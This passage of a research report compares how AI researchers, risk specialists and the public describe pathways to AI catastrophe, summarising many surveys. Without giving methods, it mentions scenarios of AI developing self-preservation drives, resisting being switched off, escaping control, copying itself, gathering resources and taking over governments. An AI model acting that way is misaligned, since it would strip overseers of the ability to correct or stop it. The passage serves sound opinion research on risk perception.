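A few related worries fell into other categories: alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together with existential risk, these categories account for at most 10.4 percent of researchers, since some answers may have fallen into more than one.

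Karanam thinks the result corrects media coverage of extinction, and it does show that most AI researchers worry more about something else. But the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because the question was only about people's greatest worry. Someone may think there is a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity and still worry more about their job or about fake videos in the next election.

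Many researchers are probably in this position. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) directly asked people who publish AI research how likely extinction or a similarly severe loss of power is, and the median answer was 5 percent. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it suggests that a typical AI researcher will give that estimate when asked and won't bring up the risk otherwise.

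AI researchers seldom mention extinction when asked an open question. If lay people also seldom mention it, comparing their open answers with experts' ratings of a closed list would exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

The researchers also said little about how AI would cause harm. Many gave about as much detail as a member of the public who writes "bad people using it". Few of those who wrote about misuse described a particular use, and none of the 50 categories is for biological weapons, nuclear war or AI that copies itself. Some researchers may have had these in mind, since an answer like "bioweapons" would presumably have been counted under malicious use.

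### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

For years, the best-known figures on expert opinion came from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. A successor came out in September 2026, so the 2023 answers now serve as a record of what researchers thought in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Such answers can become outdated quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved up from 2060 to 2047, although the median estimates for extinction did not change.

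Some respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", while others estimated the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause it. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Yet the median was 5 percent for the broad question and 10 percent for the narrow one, and the narrow question also had the higher median in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Both questions also cover disempowerment, so neither median is an estimate of extinction alone.

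Researchers in the survey also rated how much concern each of eleven listed scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86 percent for the spread of false information, 79 percent for the manipulation of public opinion and 73 percent for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Engineered viruses have no category of their own in the London survey, but most researchers here expressed concern about that scenario when it was presented to them. Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating could mean that respondents thought a scenario was likely, terrible or both.

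On another question, 55 percent of the researchers who answered thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right about some of those concerns. But the researchers' own median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, so they can hardly attribute all concern about it to public confusion.

### Why specialists disagree

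Risk researchers take existential catastrophe more seriously than most, but they don't agree on how it would happen. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) approached 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 responded. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over; many AI systems that seek influence and eventually escape human control; AI that pursues easily measured targets until people have gradually lost control of the future; a war made worse by AI; and deliberate misuse of AI. No scenario was a clear favorite, and the researchers disagreed considerably.

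The question assumed a catastrophe, so the answers don't show how likely these researchers thought one was. The researchers didn't share a single account of how it would happen, so there was no expert consensus for the public to have missed. Hostile superintelligence, the closest of the five scenarios to a film plot, was one of several credible candidates.

AI experts as a whole disagree more deeply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The experts' answers to nine statements formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, agreeing that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would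 develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

The split between professional groups is narrower than these labels suggest. Safety researchers and academics disagreed much more about whether people can always turn AI off than about whether advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on turning AI off and academics averaged 2.93. On self-preservation drives, safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

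Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. About 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument for why AI systems would seek resources. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

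An experiment within the survey counts somewhat against the unfamiliarity explanation. Respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story, and their views hardly changed. But a short passage can teach only so much, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. The survey also found support for two views that look opposed, with 77 percent agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreeing that such risks are generally overstated.

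### How the choice of respondents affects the results

Each survey recruited a different kind of expert, and these differences don't all affect the results in the same direction. The Delphi study recruited its panel through direct invitations, colleagues' referrals and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. People who specialize in AI risk and volunteer to rate it are likely to be more worried than the average AI researcher. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may be especially worried about their own specialty.

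That second effect weakens comparisons between risks. If specialists in environmental harm and in weapons each exaggerate their own subject, the 12 percent that both risks received with mitigations partly reflects who rated them. One question avoids this problem because it let all the experts choose their top three concerns from the full list. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent of experts chose it. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had come twentieth for severity when specialists rated their own subjects.

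Grace and colleagues heard back from 15 percent of the researchers they reached. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not appeal mainly to people with strong opinions about risk, and they paid respondents $50. They found no sign of a large bias, although respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10 percent and did not check for this kind of bias. Karanam gives no response rate for the London survey. The 2021 survey had the highest response rate, at 56 percent, but the people it surveyed held jobs that someone who considered AI risk a foolish subject would seldom have taken.

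### Which pathways have broad support

Support is most convincing when it persists across different experts and different kinds of question. The columns below measure different things, so entries should be compared within a column rather than across a row.

| Pathway | Named in the London survey | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern, 2023 | Chance of catastrophe, Delphi panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 10.6% | 73% (dangerous groups) | 21.0% (weapons and cyberattacks) |
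| False information | 8.8% | 86% | 12.8% |
| Jobs and inequality | 7.1% (jobs), 3.8% (inequality) | 71% (inequality) | 11% even with mitigations |
| Concentrated power | 3.9% | 73% (authoritarian rulers) | 18.0% |

Many of the experts surveyed consider all four serious harms. Only deliberate misuse has an obvious way of killing millions of people, and the surveys give little detail about how that would happen. The Delphi category combines malware, autonomous weapons, pathogens and nuclear weapons, so its 21 percent can't show whether the panel feared a pandemic more than a cyberattack.

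Risk specialists and many AI researchers give loss of control a substantial probability when asked about it in a survey, but few researchers name it first. Safety researchers are much more confident than academics that an off switch would fail.

Autonomous replication and resource acquisition have clear support only among risk specialists, who write about them at length. No survey covered here asked about replication separately, though the Delphi study includes it in a long definition of dangerous capabilities. On resource acquisition, the nearest evidence is a 2023 question about eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043. The median researcher gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. A member of the public who has never pictured an AI copying itself or gathering resources may therefore differ from the people who write safety frameworks but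 have much in common with the average AI researcher.

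## What people say in their own words about AI and human extinction

Nobody appears to have published a study that asks a large sample of people to describe in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe, then counts how many describe each pathway. Researchers have instead asked people what might wipe out humanity, why they reject warnings about AI, and what they think AI is. Anyone who wants to know which pathways the public has in mind has to infer them from these answers.

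### Asking for three causes of extinction

For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question did not mention AI, so the answers show how many people think of it without prompting. Elsey and Moss, who work at the think tank Rethink Priorities, ran the survey from July 31 to August 2, 2024, on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 1,452 respondents after checking answer quality.

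A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted each answer into one of 20 categories and then checked the sorting in a separate step. The researchers reviewed and corrected the results by hand. They thought the model had sorted the answers very well, but they had not formally measured its accuracy. The lack of a formal measurement is probably a minor problem for answers about AI, because an answer that contains "AI" or "robots" is easy to recognize.

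An estimated 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, and 25 percent asteroids or other cosmic events, based on answers weighted to match that population. An estimated 10 percent would name natural disasters and 9 percent AI.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization, had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people a similar question as part of a study of messages about AI risk. Elsey and Moss report that about 7 percent of its US respondents and 11 percent of its Dutch ones named AI among the top three causes of extinction by 2100. Roughly one person in ten named AI in all three countries, and the differences between them may not mean much because the US and Dutch samples were much smaller than the British one.

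These figures show that some people think of AI as a cause of extinction, but they show almost nothing about what those people expect it to do. Someone who writes "AI" hasn't said why or how it would cause extinction. The British category included any reference to robots, AI or artificial intelligence, with no subdivisions. Roughly 130 respondents must have given such an answer. A researcher could reread those answers for explanations of how AI would cause extinction, although many are probably only a word or two long.

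The share of people who name AI also depends on what else they list. Among supporters of the main parties, Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. Elsey and Moss had no ready explanation and advise caution, but they suggest that Reform voters may have had a space left on their lists because they were much less likely to name climate change.

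### AI as a rival to war and disease

The polling company YouGov asks a similar question but has respondents choose from a list of answers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted from August 14 to 16, 2025, 1,128 US adult citizens chose up to three likely causes of extinction. Elsey and Moss also report the results of a 2023 British YouGov poll, so responses to an open question and a closed list can be compared within the same country.

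| Cause | Britain 2024, open question | Britain 2023, closed list | US 2025, closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 42% (with other weapons of mass destruction) | 55% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid or meteor | 25% (all cosmic events) | 20% | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 9% | 17% | 16% |

In Britain, the share of people naming AI was about twice as high when they chose from YouGov's list, which included it, as when they answered an open question. Most other causes were named less often from the list, partly because people picked about two causes from it, while nearly everyone in the open survey named three. Nuclear war was also named more often from the list, but probably because many people answering the open question seem to have written about war in general, which had its own category. When Elsey and Moss combined all the answers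 about war and weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75 percent.

They offer two explanations for the AI result. People may not think of extinction by AI until somebody suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so because it sounds silly, until a pollster's list makes it an acceptable answer. Only the first would mean that people don't think of AI on their own. The two polls were about a year apart, so opinion may also have changed, though concern would have had to fall by nearly half in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

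A deeper problem with both kinds of question is that they treat AI as an alternative to pandemics and war, when in expert accounts AI often contributes to them. In one such account, a terrorist uses AI to help make a pathogen that causes a pandemic. In the 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, one of the five scenarios was a war that AI had made worse. The same extinction could therefore be attributed to either AI or a pandemic, which makes it hard to say which is the likelier cause.

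The YouGov poll doesn't show how many Americans see an AI-assisted pandemic as one of the most likely causes of extinction. Someone who believes that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus that kills everyone could choose "a pandemic", "robots / artificial intelligence", or both. The share with this scenario in mind could be anywhere from zero to 42 percent. The upper figure assumes that everyone who chose either answer had it in mind and that nobody chose both. For a nuclear war that AI starts, the same reasoning gives a range from zero to 71 percent.

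The 16 percent figure is also a poor measure of how many people think AI could destroy humanity, because respondents could choose only their top three causes. In another US poll, reported by Android Central, 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

A better list would be hard to write. For one earlier US poll, YouGov drew up nine possible causes from several sources, including answers to an open question in a previous poll. This is a sensible way to avoid leaving out a common fear, but people who answer in a word or two tend to write "war", "disease" or "AI", so a list built from such answers will treat these as separate causes. To measure belief in AI-assisted pandemics, a pollster would have to offer "a pandemic created with the help of AI" as an option, or ask people who chose a pandemic how they thought it would start.

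### Why some people reject the warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey that asked 1,101 Americans, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed with the statement and why. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could count under several.

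| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it (not sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough) | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The statement probably prompted many of the answers in the first row by inviting people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent disagreed because "threats like pandemics and nuclear war are much more dangerous than AI taking over". This person treated an AI takeover and a pandemic as separate events. An expert who worries that AI could help people create biological weapons could agree with this respondent and still want AI companies to do more about pandemics.

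Several of the less common reasons concern what an AI would need before it could be dangerous. About 30 people mentioned control. Some thought an AI can do only what its programmers tell it to, and one could not see why the computer running it "cannot just be shut off". About 17 people thought AI lacked the necessary mind. One argued that AI has no reason to take over because it does not experience emotion. Two people mentioned a body, and one asked how AI could possibly make us extinct without one. Together, these objections imply that a dangerous AI would have to be a conscious machine with its own desires that has escaped its makers and can act physically in the world, which a chatbot obviously is not.

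The pathways experts describe require much less than this. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen would prefer an obedient AI, so human control is no protection if the wrong person has it. The argument that an AI would acquire resources doesn't depend on whether it feels anything. An AI could also break into a power company's network without a body. The objection about bodies is partly right, though, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

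Rethink Priorities suggests that many of the statements about control rest on misunderstandings. This seems right for the belief that AI does only what its programmers wrote, which the coin experiment contradicts. It seems less right for the belief that an off switch would work, which many of the academics in Field's survey share.

These numbers are weak evidence of public opinion. The 17 people who thought AI incapable are about 1.5 percent of everyone Rethink Priorities recruited, and the two who mentioned a body are about 0.2 percent. The 342 had a median age of 30, and the researchers did not weight them to match the US population. The true share of Americans who think a dangerous AI would need a body could be far higher than 0.2 percent, because nobody asked the other respondents about it. People tend to give the first reason that seems good enough, and Rethink Priorities warns that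 some stated reasons may be rationalizations.

Rethink Priorities did not formally code the explanations of people who agreed with the statement, which might have been more revealing because these people presumably had some disaster in mind. Many of them simply repeated that AI was risky and that people should take it seriously, so their answers were about as vague as those of the AI researchers in the London survey.

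### Two-hour interviews about AI

In October 2020 the FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how people think about social issues, held 25 interviews of about two hours each over Zoom. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reports what people said. The method resembles the open interviews in the mental models approach. The interviewers began with broad questions about technology, computers and AI and let people take the conversation where they liked. They then asked about AI in two of three fields: policing, child welfare and health care.

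The analysts looked for assumptions that appeared in the large majority of the interviews, including ones people relied on but never stated. The FrameWorks Institute considered 25 interviews enough, for much the same reason that Morgan's team accepted about twenty. The sample was varied but well educated, since only one of the 25 people had no education beyond high school. The interviews took place two years before ChatGPT and were about AI's effects on society. They cannot show how common a belief about extinction is today.

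The interviewees mostly used "AI" to mean new and impressive technology, especially "smart" devices. They thought of Alexa and the Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over the world, although they talked about robots too. Conklin and colleagues trace the takeover idea to the assumption that AI will keep getting better. On that assumption, AI will eventually be better than humans and replace them, first in particular jobs and finally in charge of everything, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

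The interviewees' story ends the same way as some expert accounts of loss of control, but it leaves out much of the middle. They assumed that power comes with ability, whereas in the expert account of resource acquisition a capable system still has to gain power while people try to stop it. Someone who leaves out this stage may well find a takeover inevitable, because the story has no point at which anyone could intervene, or absurd, because it includes no particular means by which the machine could win.

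The interviewees sometimes thought of intelligence as storing and retrieving information, which they assumed machines did better, and sometimes as creativity and feeling, in which they assumed humans were superior. One person said that robots caring for children or sick patients was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". The same people could therefore believe both that AI would overtake humanity and that it could never do a nurse's job.

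Interviewees also saw technology as objective and its makers as well-meaning. When AI did harm, they blamed either a glitch or a "bad actor" who had chosen to misuse it. The bad actor is the closest the interviews come to misuse as experts describe it, but these answers probably don't reflect a fear of bioterrorism. The interviews were about policing and health care, so the bad actor was usually somebody abusing an ordinary system, and the remedies people proposed included training users and having companies police themselves.

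FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists "AI versus humans" and "bad actors" among the main assumptions that still shape public thinking. In a pilot survey, FrameWorks researchers asked 250 people to define AI in their own words and found four themes: AI imitates human intelligence, humans create it, it is a form of computation, and it is a sentient, autonomous entity. Some people therefore hold the last view, but the pilot doesn't show how many. Although the pilot was published later, it was conducted before a series of experiments that began in July 2022, and so before ChatGPT.

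In the later interviews and focus groups, participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious. FrameWorks reports this as an impression and gives no number, but it fits well with the responses of people who rejected the CAIS statement because computers have no feelings. Both groups assumed that the danger depends on whether AI is conscious. Consciousness plays no part in the expert argument, so learning that AI lacks it should not by itself make anyone much more or less worried about a system that plans well toward the wrong goal.

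FrameWorks based its account of expert opinion on interviews with 11 specialists and advocates, mainly about predictive algorithms, the programs that estimate things like where crime will occur or which children are at risk. These experts wanted the public to understand how such programs can reproduce racial and economic bias. Conklin and colleagues therefore treat talk of robots taking over as a distraction from the real issues. A safety researcher who compared FrameWorks' interviews with members of the public to a different expert account might conclude that those people had the right general idea and lacked only the details.

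### Worries about AI that fall short of extinction

A more recent and much larger survey also collected open answers, though it asked about the risks of AI in general. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults from June 9 to 15, 2025 (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57 percent rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. When Pew asked this group for their main reason, the most common answer, at 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Another 18 percent mentioned false or unreliable information, 17 percent people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent crime and other nefarious uses.

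Those percentages apply only to people who see the risks as high. As shares of all US adults, they are about 15 percent for abilities and connections, 10 percent each for information and control, and 6 percent for nefarious uses. The 10 percent for control may overstate how many people worry about AI escaping its makers. The man Pew quotes to illustrate that category worried that laws and risk management would be too slow to keep up with the technology. That is a concern about governments, and it could apply equally to AI that does exactly what its owners want. The example for nefarious uses is about criminals who fake people's faces and voices to steal identities or frame the innocent.

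The leading worry deserves more attention from people who study catastrophe than it usually gets. A schoolteacher told Pew that curiosity, problem-solving and creativity were human traits that AI "is slowly taking over from us". She was writing about children, not the theory of gradual disempowerment, but the loss of skills is an early step in that theory too. Of the pathways to catastrophe that experts describe, the first step of this one is the easiest to recognize in ordinary people's answers. It is also the pathway that a survey about extinction is least likely to pick up.

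People seldom mention extinction when they talk about AI in general. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), 44 of the students' answers about their biggest concerns for the future were about losing jobs, and nine were about extinction. The British respondents had three answers each and were told to think about extinction, so the 9 percent who named AI cannot be compared with the 3.4 percent of AI researchers who named existential risk in the London survey that Karanam describes.

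People may also hold fewer separate beliefs about AI than the number of categories implies. When the research group Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI, a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the ratings. People who worried about job losses, for example, usually worried about plagiarism too. A high rating for any one danger may therefore reflect a general dislike of AI rather than a specific idea of how that danger would come about.

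### Films and news as sources of these pictures

Many of those who write about public opinion say that people get the idea of a robot takeover from films. Conklin and colleagues think that science fiction partly shaped their interviewees' assumptions, along with deeper beliefs about intelligence and humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes two speakers who held that a century of fiction about robots had taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. Some of the Americans who rejected the CAIS statement also attributed other people's fears to science fiction, including one who thought that the worriers "watch a little too many sci fi movies".

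None of this is evidence that films shaped people's answers. The FrameWorks interviewers could hear that an answer resembled a film plot, but they couldn't know what the person would have said without having seen the film. Stories about created beings that turn on their makers are also much older than cinema, so films and interviewees could both be drawing on those stories. Someone can also imagine a takeover without the influence of films, by assuming that machines keep improving.

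Two details from the interviews count somewhat against the simplest version of the theory, in which films supply people's opinions about technology. People thought of household gadgets before robots. And although the interviewers talked at length about police using AI to predict crime, which is roughly the plot of *Minority Report*, hardly anyone raised that sort of fear. Most people favored more surveillance if it would catch criminals and child abusers. Perhaps films give people a picture to use when they are already thinking about robots or the end of the world, and matter less when the subject is child welfare.

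A correlation between watching science fiction and fearing AI would not show that one causes the other, because people who already find dangerous machines interesting are more likely to watch films about them. Differences by age are also hard to explain. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 21 percent of Americans under 30 chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11 percent of those aged 65 and over. The poll does not show which of several possible explanations accounts for the gap. Younger people may see different films and get their news from different places. They were also far more likely to say they understood a great deal about what AI is (34 percent to 5 percent), and they have more years ahead in which AI might do something terrible.

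News coverage also makes it hard to tell why people become more concerned. AI companies and their critics have given journalists plenty of frightening material since 2023, and a person who mentions AI in a survey has probably seen some of it. If concern rises after a month of alarming headlines, the cause might be the coverage, the events being covered, or people's own experience with chatbots.

To show that films or headlines influence how people picture an AI disaster, a researcher would have to control who sees what. One randomly chosen group could watch a film about a robot uprising while another watches something unrelated, and both could then describe how AI might cause a disaster. If the groups described different pathways, that would show the film had an effect, and asking again a month later would show whether it lasted. The FrameWorks pilot slightly resembled this design, but used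 a one-sentence definition of AI instead of a film. Every participant read the definition, and afterwards 21 percent said their understanding had changed. So a few words can change what some people say about AI a few minutes later. Decades of films and headlines could plausibly do more, but the pilot does not show that they have.

### Which expert pathways turn up in the answers

In the answers that researchers have quoted, members of the public describe machines taking over, unspecified misuse of AI, lost skills and lost jobs. None of them clearly describes AI helping someone make a pathogen, shutting down a power grid, copying itself to other computers, or gathering money and computing power for its own ends. However, researchers quote only a small, selective sample of answers, and the way they coded the full set could have concealed some that describe these scenarios.

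For the British survey it is possible to work out some rough limits, because Elsey and Moss describe their categories in detail.

| Pathway | Where a matching answer would probably go | Share in that category |
|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | Pandemics, man-made pandemics, or AI | 37% for pandemics, 9% for AI |
| Cyber intrusion into infrastructure | AI, general technology, terrorism, war or "other" | No category of its own |
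| Autonomous replication | AI | 9% |
| Resource acquisition | AI | 9% |

The limits are tightest for autonomous replication and resource acquisition. It is hard to describe an AI copying itself without mentioning AI, so at most about 9 percent of British adults named either one, apart from a few whose answers may have been counted as general technology. The true figure must be much lower, because that 9 percent also includes every other AI scenario and everyone who wrote just "AI" or "robots". On this evidence both are missing pathways, though perhaps partly because the question asked for causes of extinction, not intermediate steps.

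The survey's coding could hide many answers that involve biological uplift. Elsey and Moss had a separate category for pandemics caused by human experiments or bioterrorism, which most surveys lack. But somebody who wrote "man-made virus" might have been thinking of a laboratory leak, an enemy government or a terrorist using a chatbot, and the category doesn't distinguish these. An answer such as "AI creates a virus" could have been coded under AI or under man-made pandemics, depending on how the language model and the researchers weighed the two words. Many people who wrote only "pandemic" may have had no view on how it would start. The survey shows that pandemics are among the first causes of extinction people think of, but not how many people see a role for AI in them, so we can't conclude from it that biological uplift is missing from public thinking.

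Cyber intrusion is harder to judge because none of the 20 categories is for cyberattacks, power failures or the collapse of infrastructure. Such answers may have been too rare in the pilot study to need a category, since Elsey and Moss based their categories partly on the pilot answers. Or people who had the same thing in mind may have used different words for it, such as "war with Russia" or "technology failing", and ended up in different categories.

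Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by rereading the existing answers and recording the actor, reason, means and harm separately. Many of these entries would be blank because respondents often didn't mention all four.

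## Surveys that put the same scenarios to experts and the public

When a survey describes a danger and asks people how likely it is, their answers help separate those who had never thought of it from those who find it far-fetched.

| | People rate it likely when shown it | People rate it unlikely when shown it |
|---|---|---|
| **They seldom mention it** | They had not thought of it, or had bigger worries | They doubt it, whether or not they had thought of it before |
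| **They often mention it** | They picture it and believe it | They picture it easily but don't expect it |

Three research teams have asked both experts and the public to judge the same AI risks. A fourth surveyed only the public, but has the best evidence on how the two left-hand boxes differ from the two right-hand ones.

### Eighteen risks rated by voters and AI researchers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey that deals most directly with catastrophe. In October 2023, 396 registered US voters and 118 researchers who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences each read 18 scenarios in random order. They used one slider, from 0 to 100 percent, to rate how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two, and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic",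 to rate how much it would affect society.

Many of the 18 scenarios are ordinary social harms, such as biased hiring, weaker privacy and monopolies. Three concern misuse: terrorists use AI to create a biological or chemical weapon and attack many civilians with it; terrorists build autonomous drones and cyberweapons; or a major cyberattack hits civilian targets such as power grids. Three more are labeled existential: AI takes over the world's governments, civilization collapses, or humanity dies out.

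Voters rated the risks as more likely and more serious than the researchers did. The table gives the size of each difference as a coefficient from a statistical model. A plus sign means that the group named first gave higher ratings, or that the scenario named first received them.

| Comparison | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Voters against researchers, all scenarios | +0.31 | +0.65 |
| Existential scenarios against others, both groups together | −1.49 | +0.96 |
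| Voters' additional excess for misuse | +0.32 | +0.60 |
| Voters against researchers, existential scenarios | +0.66 | No figure in the text |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not state the units, but the type of model they used normally gives coefficients in log-odds. If these are log-odds, a scenario that researchers gave a 30 percent chance would get about 37 percent from voters, and an impact that researchers rated 50 on their 100-point slider would get about 66. If the units are standard deviations instead, the gap in likelihood is small by the usual conventions and the gap in impact is moderate. In either case, the gap in impact is about twice the gap in likelihood.

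Experts and the public agreed on the broad pattern, judging the existential scenarios much less likely and much more serious than the others. If the difference in likelihood is read as a change in log-odds, it would lower a 50 percent chance to 18 percent.

Voters gave higher ratings than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for the misuse scenarios than for the rest, especially on impact. The extra gap in likelihood is less certain. Given the margin of error, it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the reported figure. Voters also rated the existential scenarios as more likely than the researchers did, so the public's greater concern isn't limited to misuse.

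These coefficients describe groups of scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also chart the ratings of single scenarios and have put the anonymized data online, so anyone could check whether biological weapons or cyberattacks account for more of the misuse result. The coefficients show only that voters gave higher ratings than researchers, and both groups' ratings could be low. But according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, both groups considered misuse about as likely and as serious as social risks that people already worry about.

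Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical disasters likely, and those who expected geopolitical disasters tended to expect a collapse of civilization or extinction. The researchers' ratings were less strongly correlated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues infer that voters link misuse to political risks, and those in turn to catastrophe. Some voters may well think this way, but the same correlations would appear if voters who dislike AI rated every risk as likely, without any idea of how one event leads to another.

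### Rogue AI and criminal misuse in Germany

The survey by Brauner and colleagues covers everyday life more than catastrophe. Most of its 71 statements about AI ten years from now are about topics such as jobs, medicine and relationships. A few concern loss of control or human extinction, but none mentions a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The ratings run from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen") and are not probabilities.

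| In ten years, AI ... | Experts' likelihood | Public's likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +56.9 | +33.6 |
| makes political decisions | +4.0 | −17.0 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |

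The top row is compatible with the American result, even though here the experts thought misuse more likely than the public did. "Misused by criminals" covers a faked phone call from a grandchild as well as a pathogen, so experts can be nearly certain that criminals will use AI and still doubt that terrorists will kill thousands of people with it.

The public's ratings are closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' in every row except the one about political decisions. Across all 71 statements, the public's averages range from −46 to +69 and the experts' from −76 to +91. Guessing may explain part of this difference, because if many people have no idea and answer more or less at random, the average moves toward zero. The public would then look more worried than experts about anything experts consider almost impossible, and less worried about anything experts consider almost certain.

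Some of the answers are hard to take at face value. Respondents also rated how positive or negative each development would be, and the public's average for the destruction of humanity was −43. An average that high means at least 28 percent of the people who rated the statement chose something other than the most negative option. Many of them were probably clicking through or did not take the statement seriously, though a few may welcome the end of humanity. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of about 10 percent for the experts. Brauner and colleagues think that such short statements elicit emotional reactions more than careful judgments.

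Guessing can't explain the whole difference, though. Experts ranked the destruction of humanity as the least likely of the 71 developments, while the public ranked nine others as even less likely, including AI creating many jobs and AI acting according to moral concepts. The two groups were also on opposite sides of the midpoint on whether humans will lose control of AI.

The German public was more inclined than experts to expect a loss of control to AI, but experts thought it more likely that AI would make decisions affecting people's lives, make political decisions, and decide on loans, hiring and firing. In the expert account of gradual disempowerment, people lose control by handing over decisions like these. The public may be imagining AI seizing control rather than institutions giving it away, but this is a guess, because the survey did not ask for reasons. Only about 25 experts rated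 each statement, so gaps of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance.

### Everyday harms and what AI can do

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, reports a much larger paired survey, in which the public was more worried than experts about some things but not all. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences on subjects ranging from engineering to ethics.

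The concerns the study compared are about everyday harm. The public was much more concerned about job losses, with 56 percent extremely or very concerned, compared with 25 percent of experts. The public was also more concerned about losing human connection (57 percent to 37). But the two groups were equally concerned about bias (55 percent each), and slightly more experts than members of the public were concerned about people getting inaccurate information (70 percent to 66). *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study, reports that roughly two-thirds of experts were highly concerned about AI impersonating people, and that the public was even more concerned.

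The public expects more harm from AI than experts do but thinks less of its abilities. None of these results measure belief in catastrophe, but this one bears on how people reason about it. Only 19 percent of the public thought today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 51 percent of experts. Of the public, 64 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but only 33 percent expected fewer jobs for truck drivers. Experts showed the reverse pattern, with 39 percent expecting fewer jobs overall and 62 percent expecting fewer for truck drivers.

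So people can fear an outcome without having a particular mechanism in mind, or while doubting the most obvious one. A voter who rates an AI-assisted biological attack as likely may likewise have no view on whether a chatbot knows any virology. The rating shows that the voter finds the outcome believable, and perhaps the culprit too, but it is little evidence of how they think the attack would happen.

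### How far to trust a high rating

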